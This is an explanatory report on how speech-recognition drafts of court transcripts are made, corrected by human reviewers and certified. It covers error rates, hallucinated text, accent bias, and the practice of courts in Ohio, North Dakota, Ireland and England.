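# Human review of machine-drafted court transcripts: how drafts are corrected and who answers for errors

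## How a court transcript is made and where a machine draft enters

A court transcript is the word-for-word written record of a hearing, a trial or a deposition (sworn testimony given outside court). In the United States, the court reporter makes or takes charge of that record. For most of the past century, this meant a stenographer, who takes down speech live on a shorthand machine. Many courts now make an audio recording instead, and automatic speech recognition (ASR) software can turn it into a first, uncorrected transcript, called the machine draft. A reviewer then corrects the draft, and a responsible person signs a statement that it is true and accurate, which makes it a certified transcript.

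### What a certified transcript is for

Transcripts matter most in appeals, because appeal judges do not hear the witnesses again and work from the record of what happened in the trial court. In *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court*, a California Supreme Court opinion of August 2026, Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero restated the usual rule that judges presume the trial court was right, and the person appealing must show from the record an error that justifies reversal. Without a record of the hearing, that person often cannot show one. In an earlier ruling, quoted in California Courts' *Shortage of Court Reporters in California*, the same court said that the lack of a verbatim record will "frequently be fatal" to getting an appeal decided on its merits.

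A wrong word can do similar damage, and it is harder to spot than a missing page. If a defendant appeals on the ground that he never understood his plea, the outcome may depend on whether the transcript has him answering "I do" or "I don't." A judge reading the certified transcript has no particular reason to doubt the answer it records.

Even when a court keeps the audio, someone has to turn it into text and vouch for that text, because in many courts the recording is not the record. Under a North Dakota Supreme Court rule (1996), as amended up to 2024, the transcript rather than the recording is official, unless another rule provides otherwise. Court News Ohio's *Partners in Justice* explains that lawyers in Ohio likewise cannot file a recording as the transcript for an appeal.

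The meaning of the signature on a transcript depends on how the signer learned what was said. The 2011 text of the North Dakota Century Code had the reporter certify an "accurate transcript of my shorthand notes", which the reporter had personally taken in the room. Under the North Dakota Supreme Court's *Administrative Rule 39* (2023), whoever prepares the transcript certifies it, and that person may have heard only the recording. In that case, they can attest that the transcript matches the audio, but they have no memory of gestures such as a witness shaking her head.

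### Who does what, in five steps

Merritt Gilbert, in *Stroke, Scope, Proof*, divides the work into capturing the record, producing a first draft, scoping, proofreading and finalizing. (Gilbert directs BlueLedge, a company that sells courses in correcting ASR drafts, so the insistence that people remain necessary is also good for business. The description of the steps is useful all the same.)

A stenographer does the first two steps almost at once. The steno machine has few keys, and the stenographer presses several together to write a whole word or phrase in one stroke. One Ohio stenographer interviewed by Court News Ohio writes "we the jury" as WEJ. Software looks up each stroke in a dictionary that the stenographer has built over years and converts it to English. Before a trial, many stenographers add the names, streets and technical terms they expect to come up. By the end of the day,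 the stenographer has a rough but comprehensive text.

A digital reporter operates the recording equipment and annotates the recording, but does not produce a transcript. Under North Dakota Courts' *Court Recording Procedures* (2021), the operator listens through headphones throughout, asks people to speak up or spell a name, and adds time-stamped tags showing who is speaking. During whispered conferences at the judge's bench, one microphone picks up every voice and the voices sound alike, so the operator notes each speaker's name and first few words. The transcriber later works from only the audio and these annotations.

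Traditionally a legal transcriptionist then typed the first draft from the recording. Speech recognition takes over this step. Voice writers use speech recognition differently: they repeat everything said in court into a sound-dampening mask, and the software converts their voice into text. The software handles one trained speaker at close range, and that person has already listened to what was said in court.

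| Way of making the record | Who or what captures it | Where the first draft comes from | What speech recognition replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stenography | Stenographer, live | Shorthand strokes and a personal dictionary | Nothing |
| Voice writing | Voice writer, repeating all speech into a mask | Speech recognition of the voice writer's own voice | The shorthand keyboard |
| Digital reporting | Recording equipment, with a digital reporter adding tags | A transcriptionist, or speech recognition of the courtroom audio | The transcriptionist's typing |
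| Recording with no reporter present | Equipment alone | A court reporter or transcriptionist working later, or speech recognition | The same typing, with fewer tags to help |

The next step is scoping, in which a scopist, or a transcriptionist doing the same work, edits the draft while listening to the audio, correcting words and filling gaps. A proofreader then checks every word for spelling, punctuation and sense, normally from the text alone. Finalizing covers the index, headings, page numbers and a last checklist before somebody signs.

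The order matters because scoping and proofreading catch different errors. Gilbert gives the example of a witness who said "his house" and a draft that reads "her house". Both make sense, so a proofreader without the audio cannot tell that the draft is wrong. If the scopist misses the error, the later steps will very probably miss it too. Scoping is therefore the most important check when a machine produces the first draft, and the transcriptionist's job becomes checking text they didn't write.

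### How speech recognition arrives at its words

The software first cuts the audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy in each slice at different frequencies. A neural network trained on many hours of transcribed speech then converts those measurements into probabilities for sounds or fragments of words. Words such as "their" and "there" sound the same, so the system also has to estimate which words tend to follow which.

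The classic formulation puts the two together. For a stretch of audio A, the output is the word sequence W with the highest value of

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is how probable that sound would be if someone had said those words. The second is how probable the words are regardless of the audio, given the language the system learned from. Many newer systems use a single network that produces the text one fragment at a time, based on the audio and the text so far, but both factors still affect the result.

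If somebody coughs over a word, dozens of words fit the sound about equally badly, so the system chooses almost entirely by which word is most likely in that position. It always has something to print because some sequence always has the highest score, even when every score is poor. A human transcriptionist can replay the passage five or ten times, as Gilbert points out, and can write "(inaudible)" if that fails. Software marks a gap only if its developers have given it a threshold for doing so or have trained it on transcripts that mark such gaps. Many systems calculate a confidence score for each word, but a plain text draft does not show it.

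This makes reviewers' work harder, because the second factor removes many of the errors that would look odd on the page, and those that remain tend to read well.

### Word error rate, and what it leaves out

The standard measure of a draft's quality is the word error rate (WER). An evaluator lines the draft up against a correct reference transcript and counts the substitutions (one word in place of another), the deletions (words missing from the draft) and the insertions (words nobody said). Then

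WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

A witness might testify, "I was at the window from nine until about eleven, and I did not see his car in the driveway." If the machine draft drops only the word "not," the WER for this 20-word sentence is 1/20, or 5%. If the other 230 words on a 250-word page are right, the rate for the page is 0.4%. The sentence now means the opposite of what the witness said, and because it is still good English, the word-probability factor does little to prevent the error.

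A second draft of the same answer reads, "I was at the window from nine till around eleven, I did not see his car in the driveway." It has two substitutions and a deletion, so its WER is 3/20, or 15%. That is three times the first draft's WER, but a lawyer could rely on this draft safely because errors like "till" wouldn't decide an appeal. A scopist should still fix them, since the draft isn't verbatim.

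Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight. It also usually ignores who is speaking, so a draft can have a WER of 0% even if it attributes the judge's words to the witness. WER is a reasonable guide to how much typing a reviewer will have to do, but a poor guide to how much harm the remaining errors could cause.

Human first drafts also contain errors. Texas's entry test for court reporters requires 95% accuracy at 225 words a minute for five minutes, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Mint carried in 2026. That allows about 56 mistakes in 1,125 words, and nobody would certify the result without correcting it. The fair comparison is therefore between a reviewed machine draft and a reviewed stenographer's draft. A court learns little from comparing raw software output with a finished human transcript.

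### Why courts are turning to machine drafts

Courts and firms mostly give a shortage of stenographers as the reason. The most widely cited figure comes from the *Court Reporting Industry 2025 Trends Report* (2025), which a consultancy prepared for the American Association of Electronic Reporters and Transcribers (AAERT), the digital reporters' association. The report estimates that the number of stenographers fell 21% over ten years, from 29,171 to 22,905. These estimates are based on association, government and state data, not a headcount, and the decline is elsewhere given more cautiously as "up to" 21%. News coverage has sometimes wrongly presented the number as a count of all court reporters. The supply of newcomers appears to have fallen more sharply. AAERT estimates that between 2015 and 2024, enrollment in stenography programs fell from 3,083 to 790 and the number of schools fell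 from 38 to 22.

AAERT's members stand to gain from a shortage of stenographers, and stenographers have disputed such numbers for years. *A Dire Court Reporter Shortage?* (Lerner, 2022) traced the dispute to a 2014 study commissioned by the main stenographers' body, the National Court Reporters Association (NCRA). That study counted about 32,000 stenographers in 2013. The Speech to Text Institute, a nonprofit that favors digital reporting alongside stenography, later projected a fall to 23,100 by 2023. Christopher Day, a New York stenographer, objected that the projection ignored new recruitment. He said that if it were right, 16% of jobs would be going uncovered, and that this was not happening anywhere. The institute's director, Jim Cudahy, answered that his figures did allow for recruitment and that Day could not know how many jobs went uncovered.

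NCRA partly disputes the shortage. In NCRA's *Pay rates often lead to replacing stenographic court reporters with digital methods* (2022), its president called the shortage claims "often a bit hyperbolic", blamed low pay in the courts that were short, and said supply was close to demand in many other areas. AAERT's estimates for Texas, which show a drop of only about 8%, give some support to the claim that the shortage varies by region. But NCRA gave its membership as more than 14,000 in that 2022 statement and more than 12,000 in a statement of December 2024. This is weak evidence that the profession is shrinking, since people leave associations for many reasons. Both sides seem to accept that the number of stenographers has fallen, but they disagree about how far and about whether better pay would bring them back.

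California has the most detailed official figures. California Courts counted about 4.2 million family, probate and larger civil hearings between April 2023 and March 2026, of which some 3 million, or 71%, had no verbatim record. This was partly because state law authorized electronic recording for minor criminal matters and smaller civil claims but not for these cases, so a hearing that had no reporter had no record. In August 2026 the state's Supreme Court ordered recording for low-income civil litigants when no reporter is available. Using a workload formula rather than a list of vacancies, the courts estimated that they needed 458 more full-time reporters on top of the 1,101 they employed.

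*Court Reporters Correct The Record* (2024), by the Los Angeles County Court Reporters Association, accused the county's court of refusing for years to fill its vacancies, which the association counted at 100. Two years later, the association cited 359 newly licensed reporters in 2025, up from 37 in 2021 (Davis Vanguard, 2026). The state's page lists only 176 new licenses for fiscal year 2024–25. Both figures can be correct because the periods overlap by just six months, but only if at least 183 of the 359 licenses date from the second half of 2025. If that pace lasts, the association's case will be much stronger. From January 2023 to March 2026, the courts hired the equivalent of 381.8 full-time reporters, barely more than the 366.3 they lost.

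When a shortage of stenographers pushes courts toward recording, typing up the audio becomes a second bottleneck, which machine drafts are meant to relieve. In 2022 Rene Arvin, who runs a company selling legal speech recognition, told Lerner that agencies that did find digital reporters then lacked the capacity to produce transcripts.

North Dakota shows how separate the two decisions can be. In November 2024 the state court administrator, Sally Holewa, proposed recording every proceeding from January 1, 2026, and ending the per-page fees that court reporters collected for transcripts. NCRA (2024) warned that official records would end up with overseas contractors. Government Technology's *N.D. State Committee Sets Stage for AI Court Transcriptions* (2025) reports that every judge in three of the state's judicial districts also objected. They pointed to a day in November 2024 when the recording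 system failed for hours and hearings continued only because reporters were there. The state Supreme Court's rulemaking committee backed the changes unanimously in January 2025, and during 2026 North Dakota phased out stenographers and began recording every proceeding. Holewa cited cost as well as the lack of reporters, telling the Wall Street Journal that a stenographer's transcript could cost a party hundreds of dollars and an electronic recording $10.

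The plan allowed for transcripts written by speech recognition. But Holewa told the committee that the transcript would stay the official record in most cases, and in early 2025 she did not think the software was ready to produce it. She said people would keep preparing the transcripts for the time being.

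## Reports from courts that correct machine drafts

The Common Pleas Court of Lawrence County, Ohio, already uses speech recognition for first drafts, although North Dakota's administrator did not trust it to produce the official record in early 2025. The Ohio court's only reporter, Tina Riedel, corrects the drafts and certifies the result. Her routine is described in more detail than any other court's, and most of the other accounts come from people who chose the software, sell it or hope to roll it out.

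### One reporter in one Ohio courtroom

Judge Andrew Ballard looked for software after noticing that transcript requests were overwhelming Riedel. Court News Ohio's *Technology Helps Court in Lawrence County Deliver Timely Transcripts* describes how she now handles requests.

The court records every proceeding digitally. She finds the audio file on her computer and drops it into the speech recognition program, which writes a draft into a Word document. The program takes less than 15 minutes to draft an hour's hearing. She then reads and corrects the draft while playing the full recording, slowing the audio when somebody talks fast and replaying what she missed. She certifies the transcript only after this review. Ballard says the technology is "nowhere close" to the accuracy that a certified record needs.

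Riedel is the digital reporter, scopist (transcript editor) and certifier. She sits in on every hearing in Ballard's courtroom to check the microphones and watch the recording software, so she has heard the proceedings before she reads the draft. This gives her an advantage over a reviewer who gets only a file, although her memory of a hearing must fade. One recent request covered eight pretrial hearings and a bench trial (a trial without a jury) spread over four years.

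The courtroom's sound system helps her too. The bench, the witness box, the jury box and each side's table have their own microphones. Riedel can listen to one microphone alone, which she says lets her pick up words she would otherwise miss. If a lawyer starts an objection over the end of an answer, she can switch to the witness's microphone to hear the answer more clearly. Separate channels should also make it easier to identify speakers, since a voice that is loudest at the witness box probably belongs to the witness. A court that records everything through one microphone would not have these advantages, even with the same software.

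The drafts are worst in back-and-forth dialogue, such as a lawyer questioning a witness. Riedel often finds these passages too hard to clean up, so she deletes them and retypes them from the audio. This weakness matters because questions and answers make up much of any trial. The software presumably saves her the most time when one person speaks at length, such as a judge giving a ruling or passing sentence. Deleting a bad passage also seems like sound practice, because typing from the audio makes her listen for every word, whereas she could overlook a wrong word when correcting a draft.

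Riedel and Ballard estimate that starting from a machine draft has cut the time she needs for a finished, certified transcript by about 50%. That figure should already include the time she spends retyping passages. Listening to the whole recording limits how much more time she could save. Suppose an hour of audio takes four hours to type from scratch. Halving that leaves two hours, one of which she spends listening if she plays the recording at normal speed. Even a perfect draft would then save her at most 75%, unless she skipped parts of the recording.

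The estimate comes from two satisfied users, one of whom now recommends the technology to other Ohio courts at an annual conference. The drafts probably do save time. Riedel has 40 days to deliver a transcript for an appeal, with two possible 40-day extensions, and says she would be "panicked" if she still had to type everything from the recording. How much time they save is much less certain, and measuring it would require controlled timings of similar jobs with and without a draft.

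### When an agency does the correcting

Many courts have no one in Riedel's position and buy finished transcripts from an agency. The agency's software drafts the text, its editors correct it, and a transcriber certifies it. Verbit's *How courts are clearing the court transcription backlog with AI* (2026) describes this arrangement from the seller's side. It says rough drafts are available right after a hearing, and the certified version follows once a transcriber has reviewed and edited the text. Verbit argues that this reduces delays, which now run to months in some jurisdictions. A Verbit white paper adds a stage in which the court's own users edit the draft before professional editors finish it.

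Neither Verbit nor its competitors suggest skipping human review. Verbit acknowledges in a white paper that fully automated tools can fall short of what official records require, and eScribers' *Courtroom Transcription in the Age of AI* reports that courts "consistently require human-certified transcripts". Both companies also sell human editing, so these statements are less striking than they would be from a company that sold only software. eScribers also warns against putting confidential court audio into consumer AI tools, which were not built with legal safeguards in mind.

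An agency's editor was usually not at the hearing and has to rely on the recording and any annotations that came with it. The editor may not know the local street names or the voices of the regular lawyers, which Riedel knows from sitting in the courtroom. But an agency can have a second and third person check the same text, and they may catch what the first one missed. This helps only if they also have the audio, since without it they can do no more than proofread. A court that buys transcripts this way should ask which of these people, if any, listened to the whole recording.

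Courtroom recording systems are starting to include transcript drafting, which makes it easier for courts to produce transcripts themselves. In February 2026, Justice AV Solutions (2026), which makes these systems, announced that its software could produce editable Word transcripts from a court's official recordings. A court with that system could follow Lawrence County's routine without buying a separate program, but it would still need someone with time to listen to the recordings.

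### Drafts that nobody certifies

A court can also hand out the machine draft as a convenience without changing the official record. Fairfax County, Virginia, has issued uncertified transcripts. Ireland's Courts Service is trying a narrower version, in which only judges and its own staff see the drafts.

TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) draws on the project's internal records. The tool, called the DAR AI Assistant, is meant to help people find a particular exchange in a long recording, such as a five-hour sitting, without playing all of it. The Courts Service says it does not intend the tool to replace its outside transcription companies. It will train users on what the tool can and cannot do, and tell them not to rely on the tool's text without checking the original audio.

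Before going live, the service tested the system on recordings from courthouses across the country because it worried that strong accents and local expressions would cause errors. People checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 word errors. Accents mattered far less than poor audio. The service gives the word error rate as 2.2%, but 585 errors in 30,000 words is 1.95%, and a larger word count would make the rate lower still. The service may have averaged the rates of separate recordings, so that a short, bad recording counted as much as a long, clear one. At either rate, the drafts had about five errors on a 250-word page.

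This is a good result for speech recorded in working courtrooms, and court systems rarely release a count at all. But the count describes the raw draft, and the planned review is very different from Riedel's, because users check only the passages they need. This should work well enough for quoting testimony if people follow the instructions. Searching is riskier. If the software has mistranscribed a surname, a search for that name finds nothing, and the judge may conclude that nobody mentioned the person. Checking the audio doesn't help if the user doesn't know where to listen.

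The service plans to give the software custom dictionaries to handle accents and local expressions, and it has a separate project to improve courtroom sound. In September 2026 the software was about to enter a small live pilot.

### England and Wales: notes for judges, then transcripts

In England and Wales, ministers have talked more about the price of transcripts than about a shortage of stenographers. HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the agency that runs the courts, obtains transcripts from a panel of private companies under an arrangement that lasts until June 2027. Members of the public usually pay the company directly, at a rate per 72 words. In a 2026 parliamentary debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, MPs described a rape victim who was quoted £7,500 and a murdered man's uncle who was quoted £22,000. The debate arose from a petition for free transcripts that more than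 200,000 people had signed.

People still transcribe hearings by hand in the Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases. Their contracts require 99.5% accuracy, as the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, told Parliament in *Law Reporting* (2025), and the government is aiming for a similar level from AI. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, so its transcript could contain 45 wrong words and still meet that standard. Sackman did not explain how errors are counted, or whether naming the wrong speaker is one. Another justice minister, Jake Richards, told MPs in the petition debate that it was "paramount that court transcripts are perfect", which is more than any contract requires or any human transcriber achieves.

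In the first trials, HMCTS tested whether AI transcription could spare judges from taking notes by hand in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, a tribunal that hears appeals against immigration decisions. It finished testing at the start of 2025. In *Criminal Proceedings*, a written answer of January 20, 2026, Sackman (2026) described the accuracy as "strong" but gave no figure. The ministry had earlier called the findings "encouraging", according to the Law Gazette. *Justice Transcribe in Courts*, a page from the ministry's Justice AI Unit, reports less note-taking and faster preparation of decisions, also without figures.

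These tribunal trials of the tool may well have gone as well as the ministry says, but they give little indication of how machine drafts would do as the basis of an official transcript. A judge using the tool has just heard the evidence and wants an aid to memory, so the judge can often correct a garbled sentence unaided. Appeal judges reading a Crown Court transcript didn't hear the evidence, so they can't correct errors from memory.

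HMCTS has separately started to study whether Justice Transcribe, the Ministry of Justice's in-house tool, could meet the required accuracy for transcripts while cutting time and cost. The ministry announced the study in *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, a press release of April 14, 2026, two months after Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts recommended AI transcripts. New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026) reported broadly favorable reactions from lawyers. Katie Wheatley, a partner at the law firm Bindmans, expected the study to cover how to verify accuracy and protect recordings of closed hearings. Brett Dixon of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked courts to keep the audio so that people could check transcripts against it. This matters because once a court deletes the recording, nobody can show that a plausible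 sentence in the transcript is wrong.

In January 2026, an MP asked how the courts would identify, challenge and correct errors in AI transcripts. Sackman promised that any expansion would "establish robust processes" for doing all three. Three days later, replying to an MP who asked whether AI transcripts would have the same standing as human ones in appeals, Sackman said that any expansion would need human review and a definition of the transcripts' evidential status. The government has therefore committed itself to having a person check the drafts, but it has not said whether that person must listen to the whole recording, as Riedel does, or may read the draft and sample the audio. The system's cost and reliability depend heavily on that choice.

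Even a very good draft would still need expensive editing, because transcripts must not reveal the identity of people protected by reporting restrictions. Readers can sometimes work out a name by combining details that seem harmless. Richards told MPs that people have to do this editing by hand, often with legal advice, and that current technology cannot do it safely.

HMCTS does not appear to have published any results from the April study. In June, HMCTS (2026) listed transcription support among the uses of AI it was exploring. The National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*, from October 2026, still described the courts as somewhere the ministry might deploy Justice Transcribe. In late February, an MP asked for an official estimate of the time that transcribing hearings would save. Sackman (2026), in *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*,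 replied on March 9 that the department had published none and that the main reason for transcribing hearings was openness.

The Ministry of Justice and the probation service estimate that Justice Transcribe will save probation officers about 450,000 hours a year, mostly by sparing them from writing up meetings with the people they supervise. The ministry's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* gives the saving as 18,750 "calendar days", which is 450,000 hours divided by 24. In working days of seven and a half hours, it would be 60,000. The estimate cannot be applied to court transcripts, because an officer's note only has to record what mattered, not every word, and nobody certifies it.

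### How common machine drafts are

There seems to be no count of how many American courts correct machine drafts. The closest substitute is the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology*, an August 2026 survey conducted with the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a nonprofit that does research for state courts. Just over 10% of respondents said their court had built AI tools into its operations, and another 17% said it planned to within a year. More than 70% reported neither.

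These percentages cover AI of every kind, and the most common uses were drafting documents and legal research. Only 116 people answered, so "just over 10%" is about a dozen respondents, some of whom may work in the same court. The survey is good evidence that most state courts had not formally adopted AI by mid-2026, but it provides almost no evidence about transcription. These percentages probably also miss informal use, since an overwhelming majority of respondents said they already used AI at work, mostly through public tools such as ChatGPT. One judge, who had lost a clerk to funding problems, described using AI tools to transcribe hearings, a use that would not appear in a list of courts with transcription programs.

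Only 13% of respondents said their court had assessed the quality of its AI data, although two-thirds named AI errors or hallucinations as a barrier to adoption. Their biggest worry was that people would lose professional skills by relying too much on AI. This worry also applies to transcripts, because correcting a draft requires someone who could have produced the transcript without it.

The NCSC addressed transcription specifically in October 2026. The Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) reported that the center had identified both benefits and risks, and that the benefits included easier access to transcripts.

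A bill introduced in Congress in early 2026 would set up a 15-member task force to study speech-to-text tools in the federal courts and report within 18 months. FedScoop's *US courts would study AI speech-to-text under bipartisan, bicameral bill* notes that the National Court Reporters Association, which represents stenographers, backs it. The association's president, Cindy Isaacsen, told FedScoop that the aim was to "pump the brakes" and that her local courthouse in Kansas was testing an automated system that had already suffered outages. Her members compete with such systems, so her account of the outages needs confirming. Estimates of editing time don't account for such failures. If the equipment doesn't capture an answer, there is nothing to correct, and a witness may have to repeat distressing testimony.

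### The error rate after correction

Lawrence County has estimated the time its drafts save, and Ireland has counted the errors in uncorrected drafts. Few courts publish how many errors remain after review, which is the figure that matters most to someone appealing a conviction.

To get from the Irish word error rate of 2.2% to the 0.5% that English contracts allow, a reviewer would have to remove about 77% of the errors and add none. This assumes that errors are counted the same way in both cases, which may not be true. If a noisier courtroom produced a draft with 10% of its words wrong, the reviewer would have to remove 95% of the errors.

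A court could easily measure the accuracy of its own certified transcripts by picking short passages at random, having someone who has not seen them type the same audio from scratch, and listening again to settle each difference. Ten minutes from each of 30 hearings is only five hours of audio. Counting complaints would be easier, but a party will rarely object to a wrong word that reads naturally, especially years after the hearing.

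Without such a check, estimates of time saved are hard to interpret, because a careless reviewer saves more time than a careful one. Riedel's estimate of 50% comes from someone who listens to the whole recording and retypes the worst passages. Another court could report 70% only because its reviewers had stopped playing the audio.

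## Error analyses: what a machine draft gets wrong

The Irish count of about five errors a page gives "till" for "until" the same weight as a missing "not". To find out which errors could mislead a judge, someone has to compare the draft with the audio and classify each mistake. Linguists who study police interviews and other recorded evidence have done much of this work, so their results need some adjusting before they apply to a courtroom.

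### Sense, meaning and sound

In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) examined every substitution in a set of machine drafts to see whether the wrong word made sense in context, whether it changed the meaning considerably, and how closely it sounded like the word the speaker used.

A reviewer can notice a wrong word because it reads oddly or because it doesn't match the audio. One draft has "Why the fix house" where the speaker said "While they fix houses", an error any reader would notice. But if the wrong word makes sense and sounds much like the right one, there is no clear sign of the error in either the text or the audio. Harrington and colleagues expect these errors to be the hardest to find. If the word also changes the meaning, the error is more harmful but no easier to notice, since the reviewer doesn't know what the witness meant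 to say.

Lauren Harrington, a linguist at the University of York, gave the House of Lords an example with all three traits. In Harrington's *Written evidence (POL0002)*, a speaker says "He does a cooki- he does cooking now", and the draft reads "He does a cookie. He is cooking now." The speaker broke off mid-word, and the software completed it with the most likely word that fit the sound, so the draft mentions a cookie that the speaker never mentioned. The same kind of error in a half-spoken name or number could matter a great deal.

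Harrington, Wormald and Buckley examined how common such errors are, using interviews with 13 men aged 19 to 29 from Bradford and Leicester, all speakers of Punjabi English. They cut each recording to at most five minutes of a single voice and ran it through CrisperWhisper, a version of OpenAI's Whisper model adapted for verbatim transcription. The overall error rate was 10.3%, and around 60% of the errors were substitutions. Of the substitutions, 67% sounded at least moderately like the right word. Some 32.4% made sense in context but changed the meaning, and 63.4% of that group also sounded similar to the right word.

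At those rates, a 250-word page has about 26 errors, of which 15 are substitutions. Five of the 15 are plausible and change the meaning, and three of those five also sound like the right word. A reviewer who fixed everything that looked wrong could therefore remove most of the errors and still leave several that change the meaning.

The true number of harmful errors is probably higher, because the three questions apply only to substitutions. A dropped "not" is a deletion, so it isn't counted in the 32.4%, even though the sentence still reads well and its meaning is reversed. The sample is also small, at about an hour of speech. It has no comparison group, so it can't show whether these errors are more common for Punjabi English speakers than for other people.

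Software can also make a speaker sound more fluent than they were. *LaCour!* (2023), a collection of European Court of Human Rights hearings transcribed with Whisper, notes that the software sometimes produced grammatical sentences where the speaker's were ungrammatical. That suits a researcher who wants readable text, but in a certified transcript it could hide a witness's confusion or a change of direction halfway through an answer.

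### Noise, overlap and who was speaking

Police body cameras move with the officer and pick up traffic, wind and several people at once. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a word error rate of 32.44% on one such recording, with 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions in 484 words. The exact rate means little because the sample is only about two pages of text. The paper also reports that noise-reduction software consistently made the transcription worse, and the developers ended up only evening out the volume. A court shouldn't assume that audio which sounds cleaner to a person will produce a better draft.

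A much larger comparison, *AI vs. human transcription*, covers 176 body-camera videos from 73 incidents, about 23 hours of footage, from a large American police department. The researchers used several measures of text similarity to compare AI transcripts with human-edited ones. The AI transcripts had much of the same wording but were noticeably worse at identifying speakers and matching them to their words, especially when many people were talking. They conclude that AI transcripts are suitable for searching large collections but shouldn't replace human transcription where it matters who said something.

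The agreement on wording may be overstated. If the human editors started from the AI drafts, any error they overlooked appears in both versions and counts as a match. Text similarity also doesn't distinguish harmless differences from damaging ones.

Speaker attribution is difficult because the software has to detect when the speaker changes and recognize earlier speakers when they talk again. If a lawyer says "You saw him that night" and the draft attributes the line to the witness, the lawyer's suggestion reads as testimony even though every word is correct.

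Harrington has found that when people talk over each other, software sometimes misses everything they say, along with the remarks on either side, even when a human listener can follow it all easily. Someone reading the transcript might then see a question with no answer, or might notice nothing wrong if the conversation still makes sense without the missing words.

Older tests show that performance falls quickly as the audio gets worse. Loakes (2024), in *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio*, ran 2022 and 2023 systems on two short clips. Some systems made no errors on a clear recording of one woman introducing herself. On 44 seconds of a band rehearsal, with distant speakers and instruments playing, the best system, Whisper, got half the words right. When Loakes tried it again two months later, it transcribed more of the speech but also got more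 of it wrong. These figures are dated, and the rehearsal was a deliberately hard case, but they are still a reason to test a system on a court's worst recordings as well as its best.

### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognition can also produce sentences when nobody is talking, an error engineers call hallucination. The best-studied case is Whisper, a free and widely used model. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested its large-v3 version on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room. It produced words on 61.9% of them. A typical invention is "thank you for watching", which is clearly not testimony, but others are harder to recognize as errors.

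The rate depends heavily on the sounds tested and on what the researchers count as output. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) gives 86.88% for the same version on a different set of non-speech audio. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 result of 40.3%. None of these figures measures how much of a court transcript would be false, because the clips contain no speech.

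The best-known figure for recordings of people talking is older and much lower. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcriptions, and judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they added violence. Many of the recordings were of people with aphasia, a language disorder. The rate was higher for speakers who paused longer, as a distressed witness may.

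Zolkepli also ran existing audio collections through speech recognition and counted the clips on which the software got stuck repeating itself or produced words where there was no speech. This happened in 0.05% of clips from parliamentary speeches, 2.94% from meetings recorded with distant microphones, and 54.70% from noisy YouTube audio. A court with a microphone at every seat should be closer to the parliament than to the meetings. But Zolkepli warns that speech collections usually consist of clips trimmed to the speech, which removes the silences where many of these errors occur. A full court recording includes those silences, such as when a judge is reading or everyone is waiting for a witness.

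Reducing the number of words the software invents can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, produced words on 16.7% of the room-tone clips. But it recovered only 41.1% of a set of phrases that people might really say, against 69.8% for ordinary large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of clips that contained repeated speech. If a witness answers "No, no, no," the transcript should include all three words. Zolkepli reduced the room-tone figure to 2.4% and raised phrase recovery to 82.7% by training on both silence and spoken examples of the phrases Whisper tends to invent. That version still produced words on 47.8% of real recordings without voices. Aparin and colleagues reduced their rate to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals instead.

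A court buying a finished product may not know which model it uses or whether the vendor has made such changes. A simple test is to run a ten-minute recording of an empty courtroom through the product and check whether the transcript contains any words.

### Accents, dialects and names

Recent tests still find more errors for some groups of speakers, but the gap varies a lot between systems. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compared nine models and found that Black speakers had the highest error rate on every one. With Whisper large-v3, the rates were 10.25% for Black speakers and 9.42% for White speakers, a difference that could be due to chance. The newer Qwen3-1.7B made fewer errors for both groups, but the gap was wider, with rates of 8.45% and 2.79%. At those rates, a page of testimony would have about 21 errors if the witness were Black and about seven if the witness were White.

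The size of the model also affects error rates. On the same collection of speech, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that Whisper's small version had error rates of 36.3% for Black speakers and 23.3% for White speakers. A court that ran a small model on its own computers, perhaps to keep recordings private, might therefore get a much wider gap than in the published results for the large one. But a bigger model isn't always safer. Large-v3 did worse than the small version on Indian accents because it invented text.

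Error rates vary similarly across African accents of English. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), average error rates were as low as 12–18% for Kenyan and Ugandan speakers, but two or three times higher for West and North African speakers. Most systems got more than 40% of words wrong on tests of African names, numbers and spoken financial commands. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) explains that ordinary words make up most of any recording, so a system can have a low average error rate while getting the names and technical terms wrong. Names and figures are also the words a lawyer is most likely to look up in a transcript.

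Tests from 2022 help to explain where the gaps come from. In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) report that four commercial systems averaged 20% errors for African American speakers, 23% for ChicanX speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers (members of a Native American people in Washington State) and 15% for Caucasian Americans. They linked many of the errors to pronunciation, especially of vowels, as when people say "pin" and "pen" alike. Each group had only four speakers, who read word lists, so the systems had little context. Those percentages shouldn't be applied to testimony or to current software.

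Errors can also be more harmful for some speakers than for others, even when overall error rates are similar. Harrington (2023), in *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews*, compared how three commercial systems transcribed standard southern British English and West Yorkshire English. Accent did not significantly predict the overall error rate, but the West Yorkshire transcripts contained more of the potentially damaging errors. One system transcribed "muddy" as "moody", an error that a reviewer could easily miss in a witness's description of someone.

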